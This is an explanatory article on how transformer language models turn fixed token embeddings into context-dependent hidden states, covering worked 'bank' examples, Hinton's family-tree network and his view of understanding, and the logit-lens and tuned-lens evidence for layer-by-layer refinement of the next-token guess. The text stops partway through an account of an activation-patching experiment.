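# How Neural Networks Refine Embeddings into Context-Aware Representations, and Whether These Carry Understanding

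## How a transformer turns a word's fixed vector into one that depends on context

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model stores one vector, a list of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary. This initial embedding is the same wherever the token appears, so "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. Dozens of layers then change the vector at each position, so that it depends on the surrounding text by the time the model makes its prediction. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this change. Some hold that the finished vectors carry whatever understanding the model has. Others describe the process as a guess about the next token that is updated from layer to layer, as a sequence of different tasks, or as something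 that falls short of understanding.

Earlier systems had only the fixed vector. Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, learned one vector per word by predicting words from their neighbours. The standard complaint is that a single vector has to serve all of a word's senses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) illustrates this with withdrawing money at a bank and sitting on a river bank. Two systems avoided this problem in 2018. ELMo ran a recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time, over each sentence in both directions and gave every word a weighted average of the network's layers. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann et al., 2018) reports relative improvements of 13 to 25% in most cases when contextual vectors of this kind replaced the fixed vectors in four language-processing systems. BERT used a transformer,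 a newer type of network, and learned to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. Most of today's large models are also transformers, but they predict the next token from only the text to its left.

### Tokens, embeddings and attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Its English–German model had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens and represented each one with a vector of 512 numbers. These vectors are the rows of the embedding table, and the model's first step is to look up the row for each token in the input. The retrieved rows form the initial hidden states (*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, 2025). A hidden state is the vector at one token position after a given layer.

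Each layer then has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. The model multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at every position it may use. A softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, converts these scores into weights. The result is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

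Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the number of components in a key. Dot products tend to grow with d_k, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products would make the softmax's gradient, which training depends on, almost zero. Dividing the dot products by √d_k counteracts this.

A model that predicts the next token must not use tokens that come later. A causal mask therefore sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of zero.

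Models run several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own smaller matrices. The 2017 model had eight heads, each working with 64-component vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the computation so that each head adds its contribution independently. A fourth learned matrix, the output matrix, converts the head's result back to full size. In this form, the query and key matrices determine which positions a head draws on, and the value and output matrices separately determine what it copies from them.

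### "Bank" after "river" and after "savings"

In a small example of this effect, the vectors have two components, with bank = (1, 1), river = (0, 2) and savings = (2, 0). All four attention matrices are the identity, so multiplying by them changes nothing, and the example leaves out the scaling, the normalization and the feed-forward network.

In "river bank", the query at "bank" is (1, 1). Its dot product with the key of "river" is 1×0 + 1×2 = 2, and its dot product with its own key is 1×1 + 1×1 = 2. Equal scores give equal weights, so attention returns half of each vector:

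½(0, 2) + ½(1, 1) = (0.5, 1.5)

The model adds this to the vector already at that position, so "bank" becomes (1.5, 2.5). In "savings bank", the same steps give (2.5, 1.5).

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how far two such vectors have drifted apart. It is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The two copies of "bank" began with a cosine similarity of 1. After one attention step it is

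(1.5×2.5 + 2.5×1.5) / (1.5² + 2.5²) = 7.5 / 8.5 ≈ 0.88

The example works because the vectors for "river" and "savings" already differ along the direction that separates the two senses of "bank", and attention only copies that difference into the vector for "bank". In a trained model, the value and output matrices can also transform what is copied, so the difference between the neighbouring words can initially lie along another direction.

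Word order matters even in this simple case. In "bank river", the mask lets "bank" attend only to itself, so its vector becomes (2, 2), as it would in "bank savings". But a single layer of this kind cannot distinguish every order, and would give "bank" the same vector after "old river" as after "river old". Vaswani and colleagues dealt with this by adding a positional encoding to each embedding, a pattern of sines and cosines that differs from one position to the next. Models with more layers can get some of this information from the mask, because each earlier word's vector already reflects the words before it. Kimi K3, an open model that Moonshot released in July 2026, uses no positional encoding in any layer. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka (2026) says that, as far as he knows, it is the first frontier-level model to omit positional encoding entirely.

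### The feed-forward network, normalization and the full equations

The feed-forward network, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to make it longer, typically four times as long according to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026). It then applies a nonlinear function to each component, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length.

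Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a way to picture the feed-forward network that goes back to Geva and colleagues (2021). Each column of the first matrix acts as a detector for some pattern in the input, and each row of the second matrix is a vector that the network adds in proportion to how strongly its detector responds. Suppose one of these detectors, or neurons, computes the second component minus the first and replaces negative results with zero. It outputs 1 for the "bank" in "river bank" and 0 for the "bank" in "savings bank", so the network adds its vector only in the first context. The feed-forward network can respond differently to the two because attention has already brought the information about the river to the position of "bank".

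Many large models now divide the feed-forward network into "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion for each token. In the first several layers of the DeepSeek-V4 models, a fixed hash function selects the experts based only on the token's identity, so "bank" goes to the same experts regardless of the surrounding words. In later layers, the selection depends on the hidden state, and therefore on context.

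Normalization keeps the numbers in a workable range. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each component. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. For (1.5, 2.5), the root mean square is about 2.06, so before any learned scaling the normalized vector is about (0.73, 1.21), which points in the same direction as the original.

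With these parts in place, the whole computation fits in four lines. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give essentially this form for the Llama and Qwen models they study:

h₀ = Embed(x)

h′ = h + Attn(Norm(h))

h_next = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

output = softmax(W_U Norm(h_L))

Here x is the sequence of tokens, h is the hidden states entering a layer, h′ is the result after attention, and h_next is the layer's output. The model repeats the two middle lines once for each of its L layers, with different weights each time. W_U is the unembedding, the matrix that converts a final representation into one score for each token in the vocabulary.

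Vaswani and colleagues placed the Norm after each addition, so it rescaled everything the vector had accumulated so far. Modern models normalize only the copy that goes into attention or the MLP and leave the accumulated vector unchanged.

### The residual stream

That arrangement makes the hidden state a running sum. The final representation equals the initial embedding plus the output of every attention and feed-forward step at that position. Elhage and colleagues named this sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel, because it does no computing and layers affect one another only by taking input from it and adding to it. Their experiments covered only toy models with one or two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, but the description follows from the equations and holds for any model that has them.

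Because each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, the initial embedding remains one term of the sum up to the last layer. A later layer can cancel it only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove old information this way. They also believed that part of the vector at one position often stores information about other tokens. The vector at "bank" may therefore hold facts about the sentence that have little to do with banks, which is why they preferred the term "residual stream" to "embedding".

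Some of the largest models of 2026 no longer use a plain sum. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) compares two replacements that developers have adopted at scale. In Attention Residuals, each layer takes a weighted average of the initial embedding and all earlier outputs as its input. The weights come from a softmax and vary from token to token, so a late layer can draw heavily on, say, the embedding and the output of layer 12. The developer's site lists the method among the foundations of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). The full method has to keep every earlier output in memory, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) points out. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a lower-memory version, which adds up the outputs within each group of four transformer layers and weights the group totals.

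DeepSeek-V4 instead uses manifold-constrained hyper-connections. It carries several residual streams side by side, mixes them with learned weights before and after each step, and constrains the mixing matrix so that the signal doesn't grow out of control. Both designs still begin with an embedding table and build up context through layers. But they complicate measurement because, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes, most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to several. Most research on hidden states concerns models with the plain sum.

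### From the final representation to a prediction

The unembedding holds one vector per token in the vocabulary. The model takes the dot product of each vector with the normalized final representation to get a score called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. To continue the example, still without normalization, suppose only two words can come next, "water" with the unembedding vector (0, 1) and "account" with (1, 0). After "river bank" the logits are 2.5 for "water" and 1.5 for "account", and the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. After "savings bank" the two probabilities swap. The final representation at "bank" is therefore used to score what follows "bank", which is a different task from recording what "bank" means. Because hidden states at every layer have the same length, researchers can also apply the unembedding to those from earlier layers,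 a technique called the logit lens.

Despite its name, the unembedding does not reverse the embedding. Elhage and colleagues showed this with a transformer that has no layers, only an embedding lookup followed by an unembedding. This model cannot use context, so at best it reproduces how often each token follows each other token, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". If the unembedding reversed the lookup, the model would predict that every token follows itself. The same direct path from embedding to output exists in every full-sized transformer, as one term of the sum.

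Some models nevertheless use one table for both purposes, as Vaswani and colleagues did in 2017. With these tied embeddings, the row for "bank" has to work both as the starting point when "bank" appears in the text and as the target when "bank" comes next. Other models learn two separate tables.

### Two meanings of "refinement"

Refining a model's embeddings can refer to either of two processes. One is training, which changes the model's weights, including the embedding table, the attention matrices, the feed-forward matrices and the unembedding. The model predicts the next token in a piece of text, and a loss function measures how little probability it gave to the token that actually followed. Backpropagation then computes how each weight should change to reduce the loss.

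The other process is the forward pass, a single run of the network on some text. It changes the hidden states from layer to layer but does not change the weights.

If a training step changes the table's entry for "bank" from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9), every text containing "bank" then starts from the new entry. The forward pass on "river bank" produced (1.5, 2.5) only for that occurrence of the word and left the table's entry at (1, 1), so "savings bank" still started from (1, 1).

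Both processes happen during training, where every step begins with a forward pass. After training, the forward pass runs without weight updates. Van Duijn and colleagues describe in-context learning, in which a model takes up a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. Any learning in this case happens in the hidden states. The statement "learning refines the embeddings" can therefore be a claim about a table that stays the same for every text, or about vectors that the model computes afresh for each one, and evidence for one claim need not support the other.

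### Tools for studying hidden states

Cosine similarity compares vectors. To compare predictions, researchers often use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. For the predictions after "river bank" and "savings bank", it is about 0.46 using natural logarithms. Csordás and colleagues use it to measure how close the logit lens's prediction at each layer is to the model's final prediction.

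A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's hidden states without changing the model. In the example, a probe that subtracts the first component from the second would separate the two senses of "bank" perfectly, because the result is 1 after "river" and −1 after "savings". A successful probe establishes that the information is present in the vector, but not whether the model uses it.

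Activation patching tests for use. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies a hidden state from the first run into the same place in the second, and watches how the output changes. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, where the model answers "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, where it does not. They score a patch by the share of the lost probability that it restores:

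effect = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

Each P is the probability of the target answer, with the Eiffel Tower prompt as the clean run and the Colosseum prompt as the corrupted one. In the "bank" example, copying (1.5, 2.5) from "river bank" into "savings bank" raises the probability of "water" from 0.27 back to 0.73. The effect is 1, as it must be when that vector alone determines the prediction. A real model may hold the same information at several positions and layers, so a single patch may restore only part of the answer's probability or none of it.

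## The view that understanding is features that interact, gathered in the final vector

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that language models understand text. In his account, a model turns words into features, lets the features interact, and uses the result to predict the features of the next word. "That is understanding," he told a conference in Las Vegas, as Buntz (2024) reports in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities*.

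One can add to this view that the understanding must end up in the final representation, because the model predicts the next token from that representation alone. This argument is based on the transformer's architecture, not on Hinton's work, and it applies to only one prediction at a time.

### Two theories of meaning

Hinton presents his account as combining two older theories of meaning. In one, a word's meaning is a set of features, so "lion" and "tiger" are close because both animals are large, carnivorous and feline. In the other, a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. According to the abstract of his June 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* for the University of Bristol, a tiny language model from 1985 showed how both could be true. The model gave each word a set of features and stored no sentences. Training used its errors in predicting the next word to adjust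 the features and how they interacted. Each word ended up with the features that helped to predict the words it occurred with, so its relations to other words determined its features.

Hinton uses the same idea to answer the charge that language models are only autocomplete. In Mounk's interview *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, he describes an older kind of autocomplete that keeps a table of common phrases and offers "chips" after "fish and". Such a table predicts moderately well, but Hinton argues that a system has to understand the text to predict as well as possible. His example is a question, where the next word is the first word of the answer.

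This argument is about the best possible predictor. Every real model falls short of that, and the argument gives no way to tell how much a good but imperfect predictor understands. Hinton's account of the mechanism is more useful here, because researchers can look inside a network for features and check how they interact. But as a definition of understanding, it is broad enough to cover any network that predicts words from learned features, however little the network can do. People who think that words need a connection to the world reject it outright.

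Hinton adds that people understand language in much the same way. He means how people represent words, not necessarily how they learn them. He told Mounk that it is "a huge open question" how closely learning in the brain resembles learning in large language models.

### The family-tree network

The model was small enough for its makers to inspect every weight. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes it in full, and *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes it more briefly.

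The network learned about two invented families, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. The two family trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relationships connect the people: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. Each fact has three terms, such as "Colin has-aunt Margaret". The network received the first two terms and had to produce the third. There are 104 such pairs with an answer. Some have two answers, and for "Colin has-aunt" the network had to produce both Margaret and Jennifer.

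It had five layers of units:

| Layer | Units | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 24 + 12 | One unit for each person and each relationship |
| Second | 6 + 6 | Features of the person and of the relationship |
| Central | 12 | Combines the two sets of features |
| Fourth | 6 | Passes on the result in compressed form |
| Output | 24 | One unit for each possible answer |

Only one person unit and one relationship unit were on at a time, so the input contained no information about which people were alike. The six weights leading out of Colin's input unit determined Colin's six feature values. These weights were equivalent to a row in a modern model's embedding table, but with six numbers instead of several thousand.

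Every unit above the input layer added up its weighted inputs, x, and converted the total into an activity level between 0 and 1:

y = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Hinton started with small random weights and used back-propagation to train the network on 100 of the 104 questions, going through them 1,500 times. After each change to the weights, he also shrank them all by 0.2%, so that only useful weights stayed large. After training, the network answered all 100 training questions correctly, with activity above 0.8 for the correct people and below 0.2 for everyone else.

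Several of the six person units came to encode recognizable properties that did not appear in the input. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the others ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same features as their Italian counterpart. Unit 2 encoded generation, with an intermediate activity level for the middle generation. Unit 6 encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to.

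No person unit encoded sex, which at first surprised Hinton. He explained that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always a woman, so knowing the first person's sex doesn't help predict it. One of the six relationship units only predicted the sex of the answer. If the list had included "spouse", the first person's sex would have mattered, and Hinton expected that the network would then have been under more pressure to encode it. The features therefore depended on what the prediction task required, even where a human observer would have chosen others.

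Features interacted through what Hinton called micro-inferences. In his example, a unit turns on when the first person is old and the relationship, such as "has-husband", calls for two people of the same age. The unit then makes "old" more likely as a feature of the answer, which helps with many facts.

The same approach could answer "Colin has-aunt". Colin is English and belongs to the youngest generation, and an aunt is a woman one generation up. That leaves Margaret, Victoria and Jennifer. Victoria is Colin's mother, so ruling her out takes a further inference. The same steps would work for Alfonso, Colin's Italian counterpart.

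### How the network did on new questions

Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights and tested it both times on the four questions he had held back. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Rumelhart and colleagues mention only the result of four correct answers. An answer counted as correct if the right output unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5, so the network was unlikely to get one right by chance.

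In the training data, the person in each held-back question never appeared with the correct answer but did appear with other people, so simple correlations would have given the wrong answers. The network must have used some of the structure of the family trees to do as well as it did.

Still, this is only eight answers. The held-back questions were also easier than they might seem, because the matching fact about the other family was probably among the 100 training examples. In all four test cases Hinton displayed, the network slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family, which suggests it was partly reasoning by analogy between the trees. Hinton regarded this sharing as a strength, but the test gives little evidence of how the network would have handled a family tree with a different shape.

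In 1986 Hinton was also more cautious about understanding than he is now. He proposed describing a unit by the set of people that activate it, to avoid "awkward questions" about whether the network really understands what "old" means. By this description, a good set of features divides people into groups that make the regularities of the domain easy to express. The experiment supports the claim that prediction can produce such features. In his later talks, Hinton made the further claim that the result is understanding.

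### From fixed features to flexible blocks

The network had no equivalent of a contextual vector for a person. Colin's six features were the same whether the question was about his aunt or his father, and context entered only in the central layer. Hinton acknowledges in a footnote that real language needs more than this, because the meaning of the whole phrase or sentence has to determine which sense of an ambiguous word like "bank" applies.

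Hinton now explains this part by comparing words to Lego blocks. The Perimeter Institute, a Canadian physics research centre, describes the version he gave there in April 2025. Each block has many hands and about a thousand dimensions instead of three. The blocks join hands, and their shapes change depending on how they connect. Understanding a sentence means finding shapes that let the words fit together. In some versions, the blocks also have gloves, and a hand has to find a glove it fits.

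The image corresponds fairly well to attention. A block's shape corresponds to a hidden state, a hand and a glove to a query and a key whose dot product measures the fit, and the change of shape to the vector that attention then adds. In a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton singled out this comparison of two vectors as a basic operation that makes transformers much more powerful. Early neural networks with a single layer of adjustable weights could not tell whether two inputs were the same.

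Hinton illustrates the blocks with an invented verb: "She scrummed him with the frying pan." Most people can guess roughly what "scrummed" means here. In a model that predicts the next token, such as GPT, each block can adjust only to the ones before it. The causal mask keeps later words from affecting the vector for "scrummed", so it can reflect "She" but not the frying pan. The model can combine the verb with the frying pan only at "pan" or later, and the vector at the verb's own position may never contain the meaning that the full sentence gives it. BERT, which used the text on both sides, was closer to Hinton's image of blocks that all adjust to each other.

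The last part of Hinton's account, predicting the features of the next word, also has a precise counterpart in language models. *A Fast and Simple Algorithm for Training Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (2012) describes models that give each word a feature vector and score each possible next word by how well its vector fits those of the context. In a transformer, the unembedding holds the feature vectors of the possible next tokens, and the final representation is the model's estimate of the next token's features.

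The features of large models are harder to inspect than those of the family-tree network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) supports Hinton's general picture that training to predict upcoming tokens pushes a model towards features that group many inputs under one abstraction. It also points out that some features may not match any human concept, and that others concern the model's own task, such as refusing to answer.

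Hinton often argues from what a model writes. In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, a 2023 interview, he describes asking ChatGPT to write about losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. It wrote that socks have inalienable rights from their manufacturer. Hinton attributes the joke to the model having sensible vectors for socks, manufacturers, God and creation. His explanation is plausible, but he infers it from the text, whereas for the family-tree network he could point to the weights.

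### Why the final vector is enough for the next token

The argument for the final vector follows from the last step of the forward pass and needs no experiment. The unembedding and the softmax compute the next-token probabilities from the final representation at the last position, so the text affects those probabilities only through that vector. Two texts that produce the same final representation must therefore produce the same prediction.

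The final vector has to contain the combined effect of everything that mattered to the prediction, but it need not keep each of those things separately. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. It might compute "France" in a middle layer and then use that to arrive at "Paris". The final vector only has to favour "Paris", so it may no longer contain "France".

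The vector is also tied more closely to the prediction than it may appear. In the "bank" example, the final representation after "river bank" was (1.5, 2.5), and the only possible next words were "water", with the unembedding vector (0, 1), and "account", with (1, 0). The vector (4, 5) would give the same probabilities, 0.73 and 0.27, because only the difference between the two components matters. Now add a third possible word, "and", with the unembedding vector (0, 0):

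| Final vector | "water" | "account" | "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 2.5) | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.057 |
| (4, 5) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 |

The two vectors now give different predictions, and the exact probabilities are enough to work out which vector produced them. For the first vector, ln(P(water)/P(and)) is 2.5 and ln(P(account)/P(and)) is 1.5, which are its two components.

Large models normally resemble the case with three words, because their vocabularies have far more tokens than the final vector has components. Their exact next-token probabilities therefore determine the final vector after normalization, so the two are equivalent. The vector can still hold a lot of information, since small differences among the probabilities of thousands of unlikely tokens can encode facts about the text. But if the final vector contains the model's understanding, so do the probabilities for a single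 next token.

### What later tokens can use

A model that writes a paragraph makes hundreds of predictions, and the final vector from one position is not an input to the next position. In a standard transformer, attention in layer 1 uses the initial embeddings and attention in each later layer uses the output of the layer before it, so no attention step uses the final vector, h_L.

The "bank" example had only one layer, so the vector (1.5, 2.5) was the final representation. If the text continues "river bank was", attention at "was" computes its keys and values from the initial embeddings of "river" and "bank", (0, 2) and (1, 1), along with its own. It cannot use (1.5, 2.5), the vector in which "bank" has its river sense. With a second layer, (1.5, 2.5) would become an intermediate hidden state, and attention at "was" could use it.

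When a model generates text, its final vector can affect later tokens only through the token the model chooses. That token goes back into the model as a row of the embedding table. With a vocabulary of 37,000, like that of the first transformer, the choice of one token conveys at most about 15 bits. The hidden states below the last layer don't have this limit, because later positions can use them directly through attention.

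The training loss covers the prediction at every position, and the loss at a later token depends partly on hidden states at earlier positions. Back-propagation therefore adjusts the earlier computation to help predict later tokens as well as the next one. In "My sister lives in Lisbon and works as a nurse", the final vector at "nurse" is used mainly to predict a full stop. To answer a later question about where the sister lives, the model can retrieve "Lisbon" from the lower hidden states, even if no final vector still contains it.

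What a model carries forward can differ from what its final vectors contain, but the architecture does not require this. Because the residual stream is a running sum, information from a middle layer stays in the final vector unless later layers cancel or obscure it. Finding out how often they do so takes experiments like those of Csordás and colleagues, who found that late layers have little effect on later tokens.

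Hinton's account does not depend on the answer. In his block analogy, understanding a sentence means that all its words fit together, and the last word's vector does not have to contain that fit. The account requires only that learned features interact to produce the prediction, which they can do at any position and in any layer.

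## The view that every layer improves the same guess

According to the iterative inference hypothesis, a transformer forms a rough prediction of the next token in its early layers, and every later layer adjusts the hidden state to make that prediction slightly better. On this view, nearly all the layers do the same job, whereas Hinton's account doesn't specify how a network divides its work among them.

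The idea comes from image recognition. Residual networks, or ResNets, are image classifiers that add each block's output to its input, a design that transformers later adopted. Researchers who deleted or reordered blocks in a trained ResNet found that it still worked fairly well. This is hard to explain under the usual view that each layer computes more abstract features than the one before, from edges to shapes to objects, if that means every block needs a new kind of input from its predecessor. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that a group of neighbouring blocks estimates the same features, roughly at first and then more precisely.

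Their condition for this is that the estimates are right on average. If aₖ is the value of a feature after block k, and A is the value it is heading towards, then

E[aₖ − A] = 0

where E is the average over many inputs. An early block can be far off for a particular image as long as it isn't too high or too low overall. Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ResNet, whose blocks form four stages. In the first three stages, the average error stayed close to zero and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the fourth, the estimates were too low.

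ResNets change the size of the representation between stages, and Greff and colleagues expected the kind of feature to change there too. A transformer's hidden states stay the same length throughout, so nothing in its architecture marks where work on one set of features should end and work on another begin.

### Why residual layers tend to lower the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, restated the idea in terms of the loss. Let Loss(h) be the loss that results from applying the network's final classifier directly to a hidden state h. A layer adds an update F(h) to that state. If the update is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

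Loss(h + F(h)) ≈ Loss(h) + F(h)·∇Loss(h)

The gradient ∇Loss(h) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. When the update points at least partly against the gradient, the dot product is negative and the loss falls. Applying the same step to every remaining layer gives

Loss(h_L) ≈ Loss(h_ℓ) + Σ F_j(h_j)·∇Loss(h_j)

where the sum covers all the layers after h_ℓ. Training lowers the loss at the end of the network, so it pushes this sum down.

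In the "bank" example, suppose the text is "river bank" and the next word is "water". Before attention, the vector at "bank" is (1, 1), which gives "water" and "account" equal probabilities and a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The gradient there is (0.5, −0.5). Attention adds (0.5, 1.5), and its dot product with the gradient is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. The approximation gives a loss of 0.19, while the true loss at (1.5, 2.5) is 0.31. The update has the right direction but is too large for the approximation to be accurate. With an update one tenth as long, the predicted drop is 0.050 and the true drop is 0.049.

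The derivation explains why training would favour such updates, but it doesn't require every layer to make one. Only the sum has to fall, so a layer can raise the loss if its output lets a later layer lower it by more. No layer computes this gradient during the forward pass, because it depends on the next token, which the model has not yet received. If "account" came after "river bank", the same update would raise the loss from 0.69 to 1.31. So at best, layers learn updates that lower the loss for most texts.

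Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this on four ResNets trained on small photographs by computing the cosine between each block's update and the gradient. The cosine was consistently negative, especially in the later blocks. In two of the networks, however, the first few blocks made changes up to twice as long as their input vectors. The researchers concluded that early blocks mostly build new representations and that later ones refine them.

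Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repeated the measurement on a transformer, the open model Pythia 6.9B. At every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. Its size never exceeded 0.05, but that is still far more than chance would produce, since only 5% of random pairs of vectors with the same number of components had a cosine below −0.0006.

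The updates point slightly in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but a cosine of 0.05 means that only 0.25% of an update's squared length lies along the gradient. To a first approximation, the other 99.75% has no effect on the prediction one would get by stopping at that layer. Some of it may be information that later layers or later tokens need.

For *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024), Brothers, Tien and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the beginnings of 330 English idioms. After each layer, they calculated the loss on the word that completes the idiom. The median loss fell at almost every layer, even for idioms that the model ended up getting wrong. The test is small and covers one old model, but it tests the hypothesis more directly than the cosine does.

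### The logit lens and the tuned lens

To calculate a loss after an intermediate layer, one first has to turn that layer's hidden state into a prediction. Brothers and colleagues used the logit lens, which treats the state as if it were the final one:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U Norm(h_ℓ)

Belrose and colleagues trace the method to a 2020 blog post about GPT-2, whose author found that the predictions moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer. They also point out that the final representation is h_ℓ plus the updates from all the remaining layers, so the logit lens amounts to setting those updates to zero.

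The logit lens treats the later layers' contribution as zero, which can distort its predictions. If those layers add much the same vector for every text, the model may rely on it as a constant, and a state without it is unlike anything the unembedding normally receives. Layers can also encode the same feature in different directions. In a version of the "bank" model whose last layer always swaps the two components, the state for "river bank" just before that layer would be (2.5, 1.5), and the logit lens would give "account" a probability of 0.73. The state contains everything needed to predict "water", but its components have to be swapped before the unembedding is applied.

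Belrose and colleagues found such failures in several model families. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the logit lens's top guess was often the token the model had just received. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also favoured some words over others regardless of the text. At most layers, the KL divergence between its average prediction and the model's was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they tested differed by only 0.0068 bits.

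Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ translates from the directions that layer ℓ uses to those of the final layer, and the vector b_ℓ stands in for the average of the missing updates. In the example with the swapped components, A_ℓ would simply swap them back. The model stays frozen while training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize

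E[KL(p_final ‖ p_lens)]

where p_final is the model's own final prediction and p_lens is the prediction from the lens. The target is what the model will predict, not the token that actually comes next, so the lens gains nothing by learning facts about language that the model lacks.

Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better across the models they tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters. They also tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. At one layer of Pythia 410M, they looked for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

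The lens also links the two meanings of "refinement", training and the forward pass. Belrose and colleagues counted how many layers Pythia 12B needed before its top answer to a question stopped changing. On all 11 tasks, it tended to need more layers for questions whose answers it had settled later in training, although the correlation ranged from a weak 0.16 to 0.66.

### Common words first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to track in detail how the guess changes. The study, which first appeared in October 2025, covers four models released between 2019 and 2024: GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers cut Wikipedia passages at random points, had each model predict the next token, and recorded the lens's top guess after every layer.

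In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the" and punctuation marks, compared with 33% after the last layer. By then, the model had replaced about 80% of the common tokens it guessed at the first layer and almost all of the rare ones. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". After one layer, a model has gathered little of the context, so a common word is the best guess.

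The model's eventual choice becomes its top guess earlier for some kinds of words than for others. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, when that choice was a determiner such as "the", it first ranked top around layer 5 of 32. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first ranked top around layer 20.

When an answer has several tokens, the later ones tend to reach the top rank in earlier layers than the first. A model asked where the Statue of Liberty is, for example, has to produce "New", "York" and "City" in separate forward passes. For correct three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token reached the top rank at about layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. This is probably because the model has to find the answer to produce the first token, whereas "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text. However, one-token answers needed only about 15 layers. Gupta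 and colleagues suggest that starting a long answer may require the model to anticipate the rest. But in a separate test on wrong answers, the first token of a long answer took no more layers than a one-token answer, though later tokens still tended to reach the top rank sooner.

The clearest evidence that doesn't depend on a lens comes from multiple-choice questions. The lens readings suggested that a model moves all the permitted answers (A, B, C and D) to the top of its ranking in roughly the first half of its layers, then settles on one. Gupta and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They ran the model on a film review that it had to label "positive" or "negative", took the hidden state at the last position before the answer, and put it into the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question.

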